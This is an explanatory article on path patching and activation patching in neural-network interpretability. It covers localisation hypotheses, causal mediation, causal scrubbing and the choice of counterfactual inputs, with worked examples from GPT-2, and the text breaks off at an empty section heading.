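# Path patching and the unexplained-effect measure in neural network interpretability

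## Localising a behaviour, and why components can be too coarse a unit

Path patching is a method for finding which routes through a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher names a set of routes from the network's input to its output, feeds a different input through all the remaining routes, and checks how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, the named routes were enough to produce the behaviour on those inputs. The size of the change, averaged over many inputs, is the unexplained effect. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks' internal parts produce their outputs, and most work with it concerns language models.

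Path patching addresses the problem of localisation, which Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) define in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. A behaviour here means the outputs a network gives on a stated set of inputs, so the choice of inputs is part of the definition. In a much-studied example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They located three attention heads (small components, described below) that push the output most directly towards "Mary" and away from "John". Finding these heads was localisation, and Wang and colleagues had to run further experiments to learn that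 the heads copy whichever name they attend to.

Knowing only where a behaviour comes from can still matter. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on a superficial feature such as the mention of a demographic group. The model is much more likely to behave well on new requests if it relies on the representation of toxicity, but a handful of sensible-looking refusals won't show whether it does.

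### How a transformer computes

Nearly all modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this fact. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

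The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Each consists of several attention heads working in parallel; GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads. A head computes a query from the current token's stream, and a key and a value from the stream of each token up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's token. The head then mixes the values in proportion to these weights, transforms the result and adds it to the current token's stream. An earlier component can therefore change where a head attends, by affecting its query or keys, or what it copies from there, by affecting its values. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each token's stream separately.

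After the last layer, the network converts the final token's stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so researchers often use it to measure a preference such as "Mary" over "John". Cross-entropy loss measures how well the network predicted real text. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability near one gives a loss near zero.

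We can draw the model's computation as a graph. Each node is a function, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, and each edge is a value that passes from one node to another. A path is an unbroken chain of edges from the input to the output. Since layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, every component has an edge to every component in later layers.

A toy network with one head, h1, in its first layer and one head, h2, in its second has four paths from input to output: the direct path, one through h1 alone, one through h2 alone, and one through h1 and then h2. Elhage and colleagues expanded small transformers without MLP layers into sums of such paths and studied the terms one at a time. In a one-layer model, for instance, the direct path moves no information between tokens, so it can only contribute statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama"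 after "Barack".

### Patching one component at a time

The simplest way to test whether a component matters is to delete it, for example by setting its output to zero. But a component may carry several sorts of information at once, and deletion removes all of them. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher replaces the component's output with the output that the same component produces on another input.

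Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with factual recall. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the researcher wants to find which components supply that fact. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in", and saves the internal values. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites the output of one component, such as an MLP layer, with its saved Louvre value. Everything after that layer runs as usual. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the layer carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Parts of the network that encode only that the sentence is in English, or that it states a location, have the same values on both prompts, so swapping them changes nothing. The researcher repeats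 the run for each layer in turn.

In this example the Colosseum prompt is the reference input, the one whose output needs explaining, and the Louvre prompt is the counterfactual input. (Many papers call them "clean" and "corrupted".) Noising means putting counterfactual values into a reference run to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the counterfactual input and restores one component to its reference value, to test whether this is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

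Noising and denoising often identify different components. Suppose a component C responds only when A and B both carry the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B still has its counterfactual value. If instead either A or B is enough for C, denoising identifies both components, and noising them one at a time identifies neither, because the other is still enough for C to respond.

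The theory for interpreting these measurements comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. A mediator is an intermediate variable through which a cause has some of its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug has a direct effect on health and an indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. On the prompt "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse", gave the neuron the value it takes on "man", and recorded how much the ratio changed. For the direct effect,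 they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value on "nurse".

An activation patch measures an indirect effect, which can be informative. On a set of sentences with gendered pronouns, Vig and colleagues found that intervening on just 10 heads of GPT-2 small had as much effect as intervening on all 144. But in the aspirin example, the drug also affects the patient's health by another route, and in a transformer the residual stream similarly provides a route around every component.

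Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* how the bypass affects the measurement. Noising a head combines its counterfactual output with reference values on the bypass, while denoising combines its reference output with counterfactual values. Later nonlinear functions act on the combination, so the two measurements can differ, and the difference is the interaction effect. The researchers ranked attention heads by importance under both methods. For a subject-verb agreement task whose two prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the Mary-and-John task with three unrelated names in the counterfactual prompt, it was 0.51, and it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. At that level, the list of important heads depends mostly on whether the researcher noises or denoises.

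### What a component patch cannot tell apart

Even with the direction settled, patching a component changes the input to everything after it, because the new value enters the residual stream, from which all later components take their input. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, before counting token positions: three to each of 132 later heads (query, key and value), one to each of 12 MLP layers, and one to the final output. Patching the head alters the value on all of them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call component patching the least specific form of intervention for this reason.

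In practice, different structures can give the same patching result. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such structures. In one, component A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also takes in A's signal and strengthens or weakens it on the way to C. Patching either A or B changes C in both cases.

Suppose that B = 1.5A and C = B in the first structure, while B = 0.5A and C = A + B in the second. In both, C = 1.5A, so changing A from 1 to 0 lowers C by 1.5. If only C receives the new value of A and B still receives the old one, C doesn't change in the first structure, because there is no edge from A to C, but it drops by 1 in the second.

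In an example this small, the sizes of the component patches' effects would also distinguish the two structures, since patching B lowers C by the full 1.5 in the first and by only 0.5 in the second. These sizes help much less in a real network, where B is one of many components that receive A's signal, and any of the others could carry an effect that B doesn't account for.

The same problem arises with a component's inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising one component at a time shows that both word vectors, the head and the neuron are all necessary, but not whether "Peace" matters as an input to the head, the neuron or both. Patching single edges can distinguish these cases. Restoring only the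 edges from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron brings the completion back. Noising edges instead shows that these two and the edge from the head to the neuron must keep their reference values for the model to produce "Prize", while every other edge can take counterfactual values.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes activation patching, which replaces internal values, from path patching, which restricts the routes through which a replacement can influence the result. In the toy network with two heads, patching h1 changes two of the four paths together, the one through h1 alone and the one through both h1 and h2. A claim that only one of these two paths matters can be stated as a list of paths but not as a list of components. Any claim that can be stated as a list of components can also be stated as a list of paths.

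This precision creates too many paths to test one by one. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 heads in each of 12 layers, or skip the layer, which makes 13 to the power of 12, or about 23 trillion paths, without counting MLP layers and token positions. Researchers have to group the paths or settle for testing edges.

### From components to paths

Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with making causal methods popular in this field in 2020, when much of the research was only about what information could be read from a network's internal values. Vig and colleagues intervened on neurons and heads and did not consider paths. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. They used it to trace connections between pairs of heads, working backwards from the logits. Goldowsky-Dill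 and colleagues generalised the method in 2023 to any set of paths in any network that can be drawn as a graph. They test a claim by altering everything that should be unimportant if the claim is true and checking that the output stays the same, whereas Vig and colleagues altered the component they thought important and looked for a change.

The term "path patching" has since moved back towards its narrower use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define it as activation patching applied to specific edges. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) applies it to the route from one head to the output, with the components off that route frozen at their reference values. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) patches from one head to another but freezes nothing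 else, so its scores include influence that travels through the components in between and do not establish a direct connection. Earlier studies also differed in what they patched. Of seven that Miller and colleagues compared, three patched nodes, one patched edges and two patched paths. The seventh, by Wang and colleagues, patched paths to find the heads and patched nodes to evaluate the result.

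The discussion below covers both the general method and the single-edge version. "Path" always means a complete route from input to output, and "edge" means a link between two components, even if the original study called it something else.

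## Writing the hypothesis down: the graph and the set of paths

Before testing whether certain paths account for a behaviour, a researcher has to state the claim precisely enough that a test could show it to be false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write a localisation hypothesis as four parts, H = (graph, δ, P, D). The graph is a computational graph of the network, and δ measures how different two outputs are. P is the set of important paths. D is a distribution of input pairs, each with a reference input x_r and a counterfactual input x_c. The hypothesis is that if the paths in P receive x_r and all other paths receive x_c, the output will be the same as if every path had received x_r. A simpler version replaces P with a set S of important nodes, and every other node takes the value it has on x_c.

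Suppose a researcher suspects that, in the Mary-and-John task, the choice of name reaches the output only through the three name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues found. P then contains every path whose last component before the output is one of these heads. The researcher might define δ as the absolute change in the logit difference between the two names, and D might pair each prompt with a copy that contains other names.

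### What each part commits the researcher to

The graph fixes the list of paths that a claim can include or exclude. If it shows each attention layer as a single node, the researcher cannot single out three particular heads. The graph also determines what counts as a direct connection. Wang and colleagues expected attention heads to matter most in their task, so their connection between two heads includes routes through the MLP layers in between, as *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post introducing a software library for patching, points out. If the graph shows MLP layers as separate nodes, the direct connection between the same two heads excludes those routes, and an experiment on it can give a different result.

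The choice of δ determines which changes in the output count against the hypothesis. A path that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't affect the difference between them, so the researcher in this example can leave it out of P.

Choosing P also means claiming that the paths outside it, taken together, are unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a layer f0 whose output is close to −x on the chosen inputs, so it cancels the skip connection (the route around the layer). Feeding x_c to either path alone changes the output, but feeding it to both changes almost nothing, because the two paths cancel on x_c as they did on x_r. The researcher can therefore leave both out of P, even though each matters by itself.

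D limits the hypothesis to certain inputs and certain replacements for them. For instance, if both prompts in every pair have names in the same places, the hypothesis does not cover how the model recognises that a name should come next.

### Exact and approximate claims

In its strict form, the hypothesis requires δ to be zero for every pair in D. This rarely holds in trained networks, because nearly every component has at least a slight effect on the output. A change in the sixth decimal place on a single pair refutes the strict claim, and the researcher can keep it only by adding the responsible path to P or dropping the pair from D. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that they could get exact agreement only by restricting the inputs severely, including nearly all nodes, or doing both, and a hypothesis in which nearly everything is important doesn't localise the behaviour.

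Researchers therefore test the approximate claim that the mean of δ over D, called the average unexplained effect, is small. How small it has to be depends on what they want to use the explanation for.

Different patterns of error can have the same mean. A hypothesis that is exact on 99 pairs out of 100 and wrong by 5 on the other has a mean error of 0.05, and so does one that is wrong by 0.05 on every pair. In the first case, the network may be using a separate mechanism for the rare inputs, and those inputs would be worth investigating on their own. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that researchers who care about rare failures look at the maximum instead of the mean.

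### A network with four paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain their method on a network with two layers and skip connections. With simple functions for the layers, it is small enough to calculate by hand:

- The first layer doubles its input: f0(x) = 2x.
- The residual stream after the first layer is A(x) = f0(x) + x.
- The second layer squares its input: f1(a) = a².
- The output is G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x).

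Substituting for A gives G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input x occurs four times in this expression, once for each path:

1. x → output, which skips both layers
2. x → f0 → output
3. x → f1 → output
4. x → f0 → f1 → output

These names leave out the additions. A path also differs from a term in a sum. The second layer squares the sum of the values from the third and fourth paths, and (f0(x) + x)² contains the product 2 · f0(x) · x, which depends on both paths. A hypothesis about paths is therefore a claim about which occurrences of x must keep their reference value.

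Four paths can form 16 different sets. A researcher who can only call whole layers unimportant can choose f0, f1, both or neither, which gives four of the 16. A list of edges can pick out any of the 16 sets, because each path has one edge that no other path uses (x → output, f0 → output, x → f1 and f0 → f1).

### Why a list of edges can fall short

With a third layer, f2, this stops being true. The network now has eight paths, and four of them run through f1. Suppose f1 does two unrelated jobs: it processes the original input for the output, and it processes f0's result for f2. The researcher wants to make this claim:

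| Path | Important? |
|---|---|
| x → f1 → output | yes |
| x → f0 → f1 → f2 → output | yes |
| x → f0 → f1 → output | no |
| x → f1 → f2 → output | no |

Together, the two important paths use the edges x → f0, x → f1, f0 → f1, f1 → f2, f1 → output and f2 → output. The two unimportant paths use only these edges, so any list of edges that allows the important paths also allows the unimportant ones.

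To test the claim, the output has to receive f1(f0(x_c) + x_r), while f2 has to receive f1(f0(x_r) + x_c). So f1 must run on two different mixtures of the inputs and send each result to a different place. An edge patch cannot do this, because it runs f1 once on whatever reaches it, and the only alternatives are stored values from runs on x_r or x_c alone.

The same thing can happen in a transformer. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives the example of an MLP layer that passes one signal from head 0.0 to head 1.0 and another from head 0.1 to head 1.1 (the first number is the layer, the second the head). A list of edges would also let the first signal reach head 1.1. A list of edges is enough whenever every copy of a component receives the same input.

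Statisticians met this problem earlier. In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) showed that interventions on nodes are a special case of interventions on edges, which are a special case of interventions on paths. Moving from edges to paths is difficult in medicine. In the aspirin example, suppose that the headaches also affect health through lost sleep. To isolate the route through aspirin, we have to ask how a patient would fare if their aspirin use reflected the headaches they have on the drug and their sleep reflected the headaches they have without the drug, but no patient is ever in both states at once.

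A variable in this position would have to respond to both values of the treatment, and is called a "recanting witness". *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in a causal graph without hidden variables, the data determine the effect along a set of paths exactly when there is no recanting witness.

In the three-layer network, f1 is a recanting witness, but here the researcher can compute it twice. The copies take extra computation, so many studies work with edges instead of paths. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) objects that patching an edge alters every path that contains it, and introduces Isolating Path Effects, a method that alters one path at a time.

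### Redrawing the graph

A researcher may redraw the graph in any way that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. The most common change is to split each attention layer into its heads, whose outputs add up to the layer's output. A hypothesis can then include only some of a layer's heads. According to Miller and colleagues, researchers usually work with heads and MLP layers and also split the heads' inputs, though some work with whole layers and others with single neurons.

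With separate edges into each head's query, key and value, the researcher can claim that an earlier head influences where a later head attends but not what it copies from there. Splitting the inputs this way makes the graph much larger. For the first block of a transformer (an attention layer and the MLP layer after it), *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) counts three edges per head plus two more, which makes 38 for a block with 12 heads. Not counting token positions, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges if each head has a single input and 32,491 if the inputs are split. The number of paths through its heads rises from 23 trillion to about 6.6 billion billion.

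The attention score can be split further. Before the softmax, it is linear in the query token's residual stream and linear in the key token's. If each stream is a sum of features, meaning separate pieces of information, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, use this expansion to trace why a head attends where it does. With a graph that includes these terms, a researcher could claim that a head attends to a token because two particular features match.

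Splitting the sequence into token positions lets a hypothesis specify where in the text the information comes from. For the Mary-and-John prompt, P could include paths that start at the second "John" and exclude those that start at "store". The two prompts in a pair then have to line up token by token, or the patch will put the value for, say, a name where the other prompt has a verb.

A researcher can also split a single activation into its projection onto a chosen subspace and a remainder, and show the two as separate nodes in the graph. They might then claim that later layers depend only on the part of the vector that distinguishes singular from plural. This requires finding the right subspace. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search, which optimises a rotation of the activation until parts of it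 behave like the variables in a proposed explanation.

A researcher can instead split an activation v into its mean m over the dataset and its deviation from that mean. The mean is the same for every input, so it is unimportant by definition, and the claim concerns the deviation. Adding the counterfactual deviation to the mean gives m + (v(x_c) − m) = v(x_c), the same result as patching the whole activation. The split therefore doesn't change the test, but only makes explicit that patching ignores whatever a component supplies equally on every input.

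Replacing the mean with an estimate that depends on the input does produce a new test. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) gives an example from a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers estimated one head's output from the proportion of open parentheses in the string, and claimed that the difference between the real output and the estimate didn't matter. To test this, they kept the estimate but replaced the difference with the one from another string.

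### How fine to go

Redrawing an unimportant part of the network in more detail shouldn't change the result of a test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give this as one reason for feeding the same x_c to all unimportant paths. If an unimportant layer is redrawn as 12 heads and each head receives its own random input, their outputs may add up to something the layer would never produce. If all 12 heads receive the same x_c, their outputs add up to exactly the layer's output on x_c.

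Splitting a component is therefore only worthwhile if the hypothesis treats its parts differently. If both parts are important, or both unimportant, the split adds work without changing the result. A reasonable procedure is to start with layers or heads and split a component when there is some reason to think that only part of what it does matters.

A graph can also be too coarse. A lookup table from inputs to outputs reproduces the network exactly, but it has only one path, so there is nothing to localise. The number of paths in P is a fair measure of simplicity only when comparing hypotheses on the same graph, since a single path between layers can contain thousands of paths between heads.

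### Claims about what a node represents

A path hypothesis doesn't specify what information the important paths carry. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests claims about that information. The researcher draws a second, simpler graph whose steps a person can understand, and matches its nodes with nodes of the network. In Redwood Research's example, a network takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D combines their results to give "true" if at least one of the two numbers is greater than 3. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number are unimportant.

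The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's output on the second input can replace its output on the first without affecting the result. A path hypothesis can include the route from the first number through A to D and exclude C, but it can't express that 5 and 8 are interchangeable. So in a path patching test with (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, that route always starts from 5.

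The causal scrubbing algorithm works backwards from the output. At each important node, it draws a random example that gives the matching node in the simpler graph the same value as before, then does the same for the nodes that feed into it. The unimportant inputs to a node come from another random example. A single run can therefore combine many examples. For the parentheses model, the final hypothesis required up to 51, with four for each of two heads, 42 for a third head and one for everything else.

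That hypothesis had three parts. The first was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string has as many closing as opening parentheses and begins with an opening one, and the third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The other two parts concerned how the heads compute this. The first and second parts together recovered 88% of the model's performance, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more ways to fail, and a lower score doesn't mean that it describes the model less well than a vaguer one.

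Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as the special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claim about which inputs a node treats alike. Each test needs only x_r and x_c, so it takes less compute, and the researcher doesn't have to search for matching examples, which may not exist. Redwood Research points out that a large collection of web text probably has only one passage with a given name at three given positions. One of causal scrubbing's creators later said that one likely reason it wasn't used more widely is that it is "moderately annoying to implement". Even causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they permit the same replacements.

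An interchange intervention is a more direct test of what a node represents. The researcher changes a node that should be important and uses the simpler model to predict the new output. In the three-number network, the answer for the input (1, 2, 7) is "false". If A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, giving A the value it has on (8, 0, 4) should change the answer to "true". In path patching and causal scrubbing, the researcher always predicts that the output will stay the same. Geiger and colleagues note that causal scrubbing uses the simpler model only to select replacement inputs, and never intervenes on it to predict a change.

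Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes an early version of this approach, which researchers used in 2020 on transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The main difficulty, according to the article, is that the researcher has to decide beforehand which part of the network to match with which part of the explanation. If all the guesses are wrong, the tests can miss a structure that is there. Path patching also depends on a good guess about P, but it doesn't require guessing what any node represents.

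## Choosing the reference and counterfactual inputs

Patching can detect only the parts of a network whose values differ between the reference input and the counterfactual input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds the components that respond to the politician's name. It misses any component that makes the model answer with a country, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

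The choice of input pair determines what the researcher traces. For "The Colosseum is in", patching from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the language of the prompt. To find what determines which fact about the building the model recalls, the researcher can use two prompts that differ in a single word, one about the Colosseum's city and the other about its country. A claim that certain paths carry a behaviour is therefore about the difference between the paired inputs, and it can be true for one set of pairs and false for another.

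Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For instance, if the counterfactual for a Mary-and-John prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. The benchmark therefore fixes the counterfactual for every prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) describe a component's importance score as a random variable that depends on how the researcher draws both inputs, rather than a fixed property of the component.

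The network also has to show the behaviour on the reference inputs. In the benchmark, GPT-2 small gets 92% of the Mary-and-John prompts right but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, so there is hardly any correct behaviour to localise on the questions. Many researchers keep only the inputs that the model handles correctly. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) does this with two models that predict a missing amino acid in a protein containing a repeated segment. The models were right on at least 99% of exact repeats but only about 79% of approximate ones, so the explanation leaves out about a fifth of the approximate repeats.

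### What an edited prompt traces

Editing the reference prompt gives the researcher the most control over what differs between the two inputs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the names appear in the order Mary, John, John, and the answer is the first name, Mary. The table shows what different edits to this prompt change. Most of the edits are adapted from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda.

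| Names in the counterfactual prompt | Right answer | What differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, John, John | Alice | The value of the answer |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The value of the answer, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The value of the answer and its position |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | The position of the answer, but not its value |
| Mary, John, Alice | None | Whether any name is repeated |
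| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All of the above |

A pair of prompts can be informative even if both have the same right answer. For example, if a prompt names Mary first and John second and the right answer is "Mary", swapping only those two mentions leaves the answer unchanged. Feeding the new prompt to every path should therefore hardly affect the output. But suppose one component signals which position to copy from. If only that component receives the new prompt, it signals the second position, where the rest of the network still has "John", so the model should now give "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

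Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that the choice of edit can change which heads appear important. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary", then restored the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, counting a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by logit difference, they found only one of the three name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, nearly every variant of the method found all three. Their explanation is that the first edit traces which of the two names is the answer, or its position, while the second traces where the model processes the values of the names.

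### Resampling, averages, zeros and noise

Editing prompts takes work, and some behaviours have no suitable edit. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add that researchers must make a new subjective decision for each task about what to remove and what to keep. Other replacements need no editing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list a random input from the same dataset (resampling), the dataset's mean and zeros, and they also include adding noise as a way to make the counterfactual input. In their general method, all of these replace the input, but most studies that use means or zeros substitute them for a component's output.

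To see how the options differ, suppose a component outputs 11 if a sentence has a plural subject and 9 if it has a singular one. These values are 10 plus 1 and 10 minus 1, and later layers use the 10 as a signal that a verb comes next. The reference sentence has a plural subject, so the component's normal output is 11.

An edited prompt with a singular subject gives 9. This reverses the information about number and keeps the information about the verb.

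A resampled sentence gives 9 or 11. If the two are equally common, half of the pairs don't test the component, and its average effect is half as large as with the edited prompt. A resampled sentence also differs from the reference in topic, length and much else, so a change in the output is harder to attribute to number.

The mean is 10. Replacing the output with it removes the information about grammatical number without introducing the wrong number, and keeps the signal for a verb. But the component never outputs 10 on a real sentence, so later layers may not respond to it as "number unknown".

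Setting the value to zero also removes the signal for a verb. Zero is much further from 9 and 11 than they are from each other, and later layers may never have received such a value in training.

With Gaussian noise, the researcher adds random numbers drawn from a bell curve to the vectors of chosen tokens. The effect on the component is hard to predict because a noisy noun vector may not correspond to any word.

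Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the model's output. It can delete information the model needs, or it can insert information that misleads the model or conflicts with the rest of the input, which they call spoofing. To separate the two, they searched for the constant value that disturbs the output least on average. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and none of them beats the best one. Any damage beyond what the best constant causes must therefore come from spoofing.

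They tested this on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean, so most of the damage from those three was spoofing. It did 89% as much damage as edited prompts, which replaced the names with other names. Zeros also gave the most different ranking of the components. That ranking had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from edited prompts, compared with about 0.83 for resampling and the mean. However, an edited prompt shares most of its words with the reference, so the replacement value can still carry information that helps the model.

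Zero ablation also tends to make more of the network look necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. We would expect this if zero ablation removes information common to every input.

Replacing neuron values with those from an edited prompt can lower accuracy more than replacing them with means, if the edited prompt points to a wrong answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports replacing the values of selected neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model. For the language neurons, values from a counterfactual input lowered accuracy about three times as much as means did. The main finding was that groups of neurons matter more for their own kind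 of task than for others. To check that this didn't depend on the choice of replacement, the researchers repeated the analysis with counterfactual values, means and zeros. The finding also held with means, though the contrast was smaller.

The case against noise is that it can disrupt more inside the network than the information it is meant to remove. On normal Mary-and-John prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the name-copying heads give the right name 58% of their attention on average. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the heads behave the same way with the two names' roles swapped. When noise is added to the second "John" instead, they divide their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally control where the name-copying heads attend. This fully recovered the preference for "Mary" after the name replacement,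 but only about half of it after the noise.

Noise also changed the result of a well-known experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. Corrupting the subject of the sentence with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 in the effect of restoring MLP layers. Replacing the subject with another one produced a peak between a fifth and a half as high. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the peak is an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping tokens produced a sharper peak than noise did.

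Natural inputs reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a two-number activation that always lies within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on the edge of the circle. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Path patching creates similar mixtures whenever a layer receives some of its input from x_r and some from x_c. The mixture is harmless if its unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but it may activate a route that the network never uses on real inputs. Grant and colleagues show in constructed examples that the output can then appear to confirm a false hypothesis.

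### The number experiment on GPT-2

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared three of these replacements on the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 usually continues with a second number, as in "20-30". After inspecting its predictions, the researchers thought it combines rules of thumb that favor numbers larger than N but not hugely larger, and round numbers, especially if N is round. They wanted to know which attention heads use N to shape the prediction.

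They ran one test for each head, 144 in GPT-2 small and 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. Each test treated every path through that head as unimportant and everything else, including the MLP layers, as important. For path patching, the counterfactual input was the same prompt with another number. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise to the input, as in causal tracing, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, and they also set each head's output to zero. They scored each head by the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions, averaged over 100 pairs. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are identical.)

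Path patching highlighted fewer attention heads than interventions that used noise or zeros. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 small suggest why. Without any intervention, the model gave a numerical completion a probability of 88.1%.

| Paths changed | Replacement | KL divergence | KL divergence among numerical completions | Probability of a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 5.6 | Noise | 0.025 | 0.006 | 82.5% |
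| Head 5.6 | Another number | 0.011 | 0.008 | 88.0% |
| Head 6.1 | Noise | 0.017 | 0.004 | 83.9% |
| Head 6.1 | Another number | 0.003 | 0.002 | 88.3% |
| All heads | Noise | 2.328 | 0.883 | 26.9% |
| All heads | Another number | 3.108 | 3.393 | 88.1% |

Noise in either head made the model less likely to predict a number, while patching in another number left that probability almost unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that the two heads help to recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise would interfere with this, but a different number wouldn't. The KL divergences fit this account. Patching another number into head 5.6 mostly changed the model's predictions about which number would come next, while little of the change caused by noise was of this kind.

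For all heads together, patching in a number left the probability of a numerical completion unchanged but changed the overall prediction more than noise did, so it is not simply a milder form of noise. The larger change presumably occurred because the heads now pointed to numbers near the wrong N.

The researchers give a further reason why path patching highlighted fewer heads. A prompt with another number keeps the network's activations close to normal, whereas a noisy number may represent something that isn't a number or that the network has never encountered. Setting a head to zero has a similar effect on later heads if the head doesn't normally output zero. But the researchers point out that nobody knows the true mechanism, so nobody can say for certain which method represents it best. The shorter list is not evidence by itself, because every counterfactual prompt contained a number.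 Path patching would therefore have left out a head that only recognises numbers, even if noise had caused no unintended disruption.

### A network with a known mechanism

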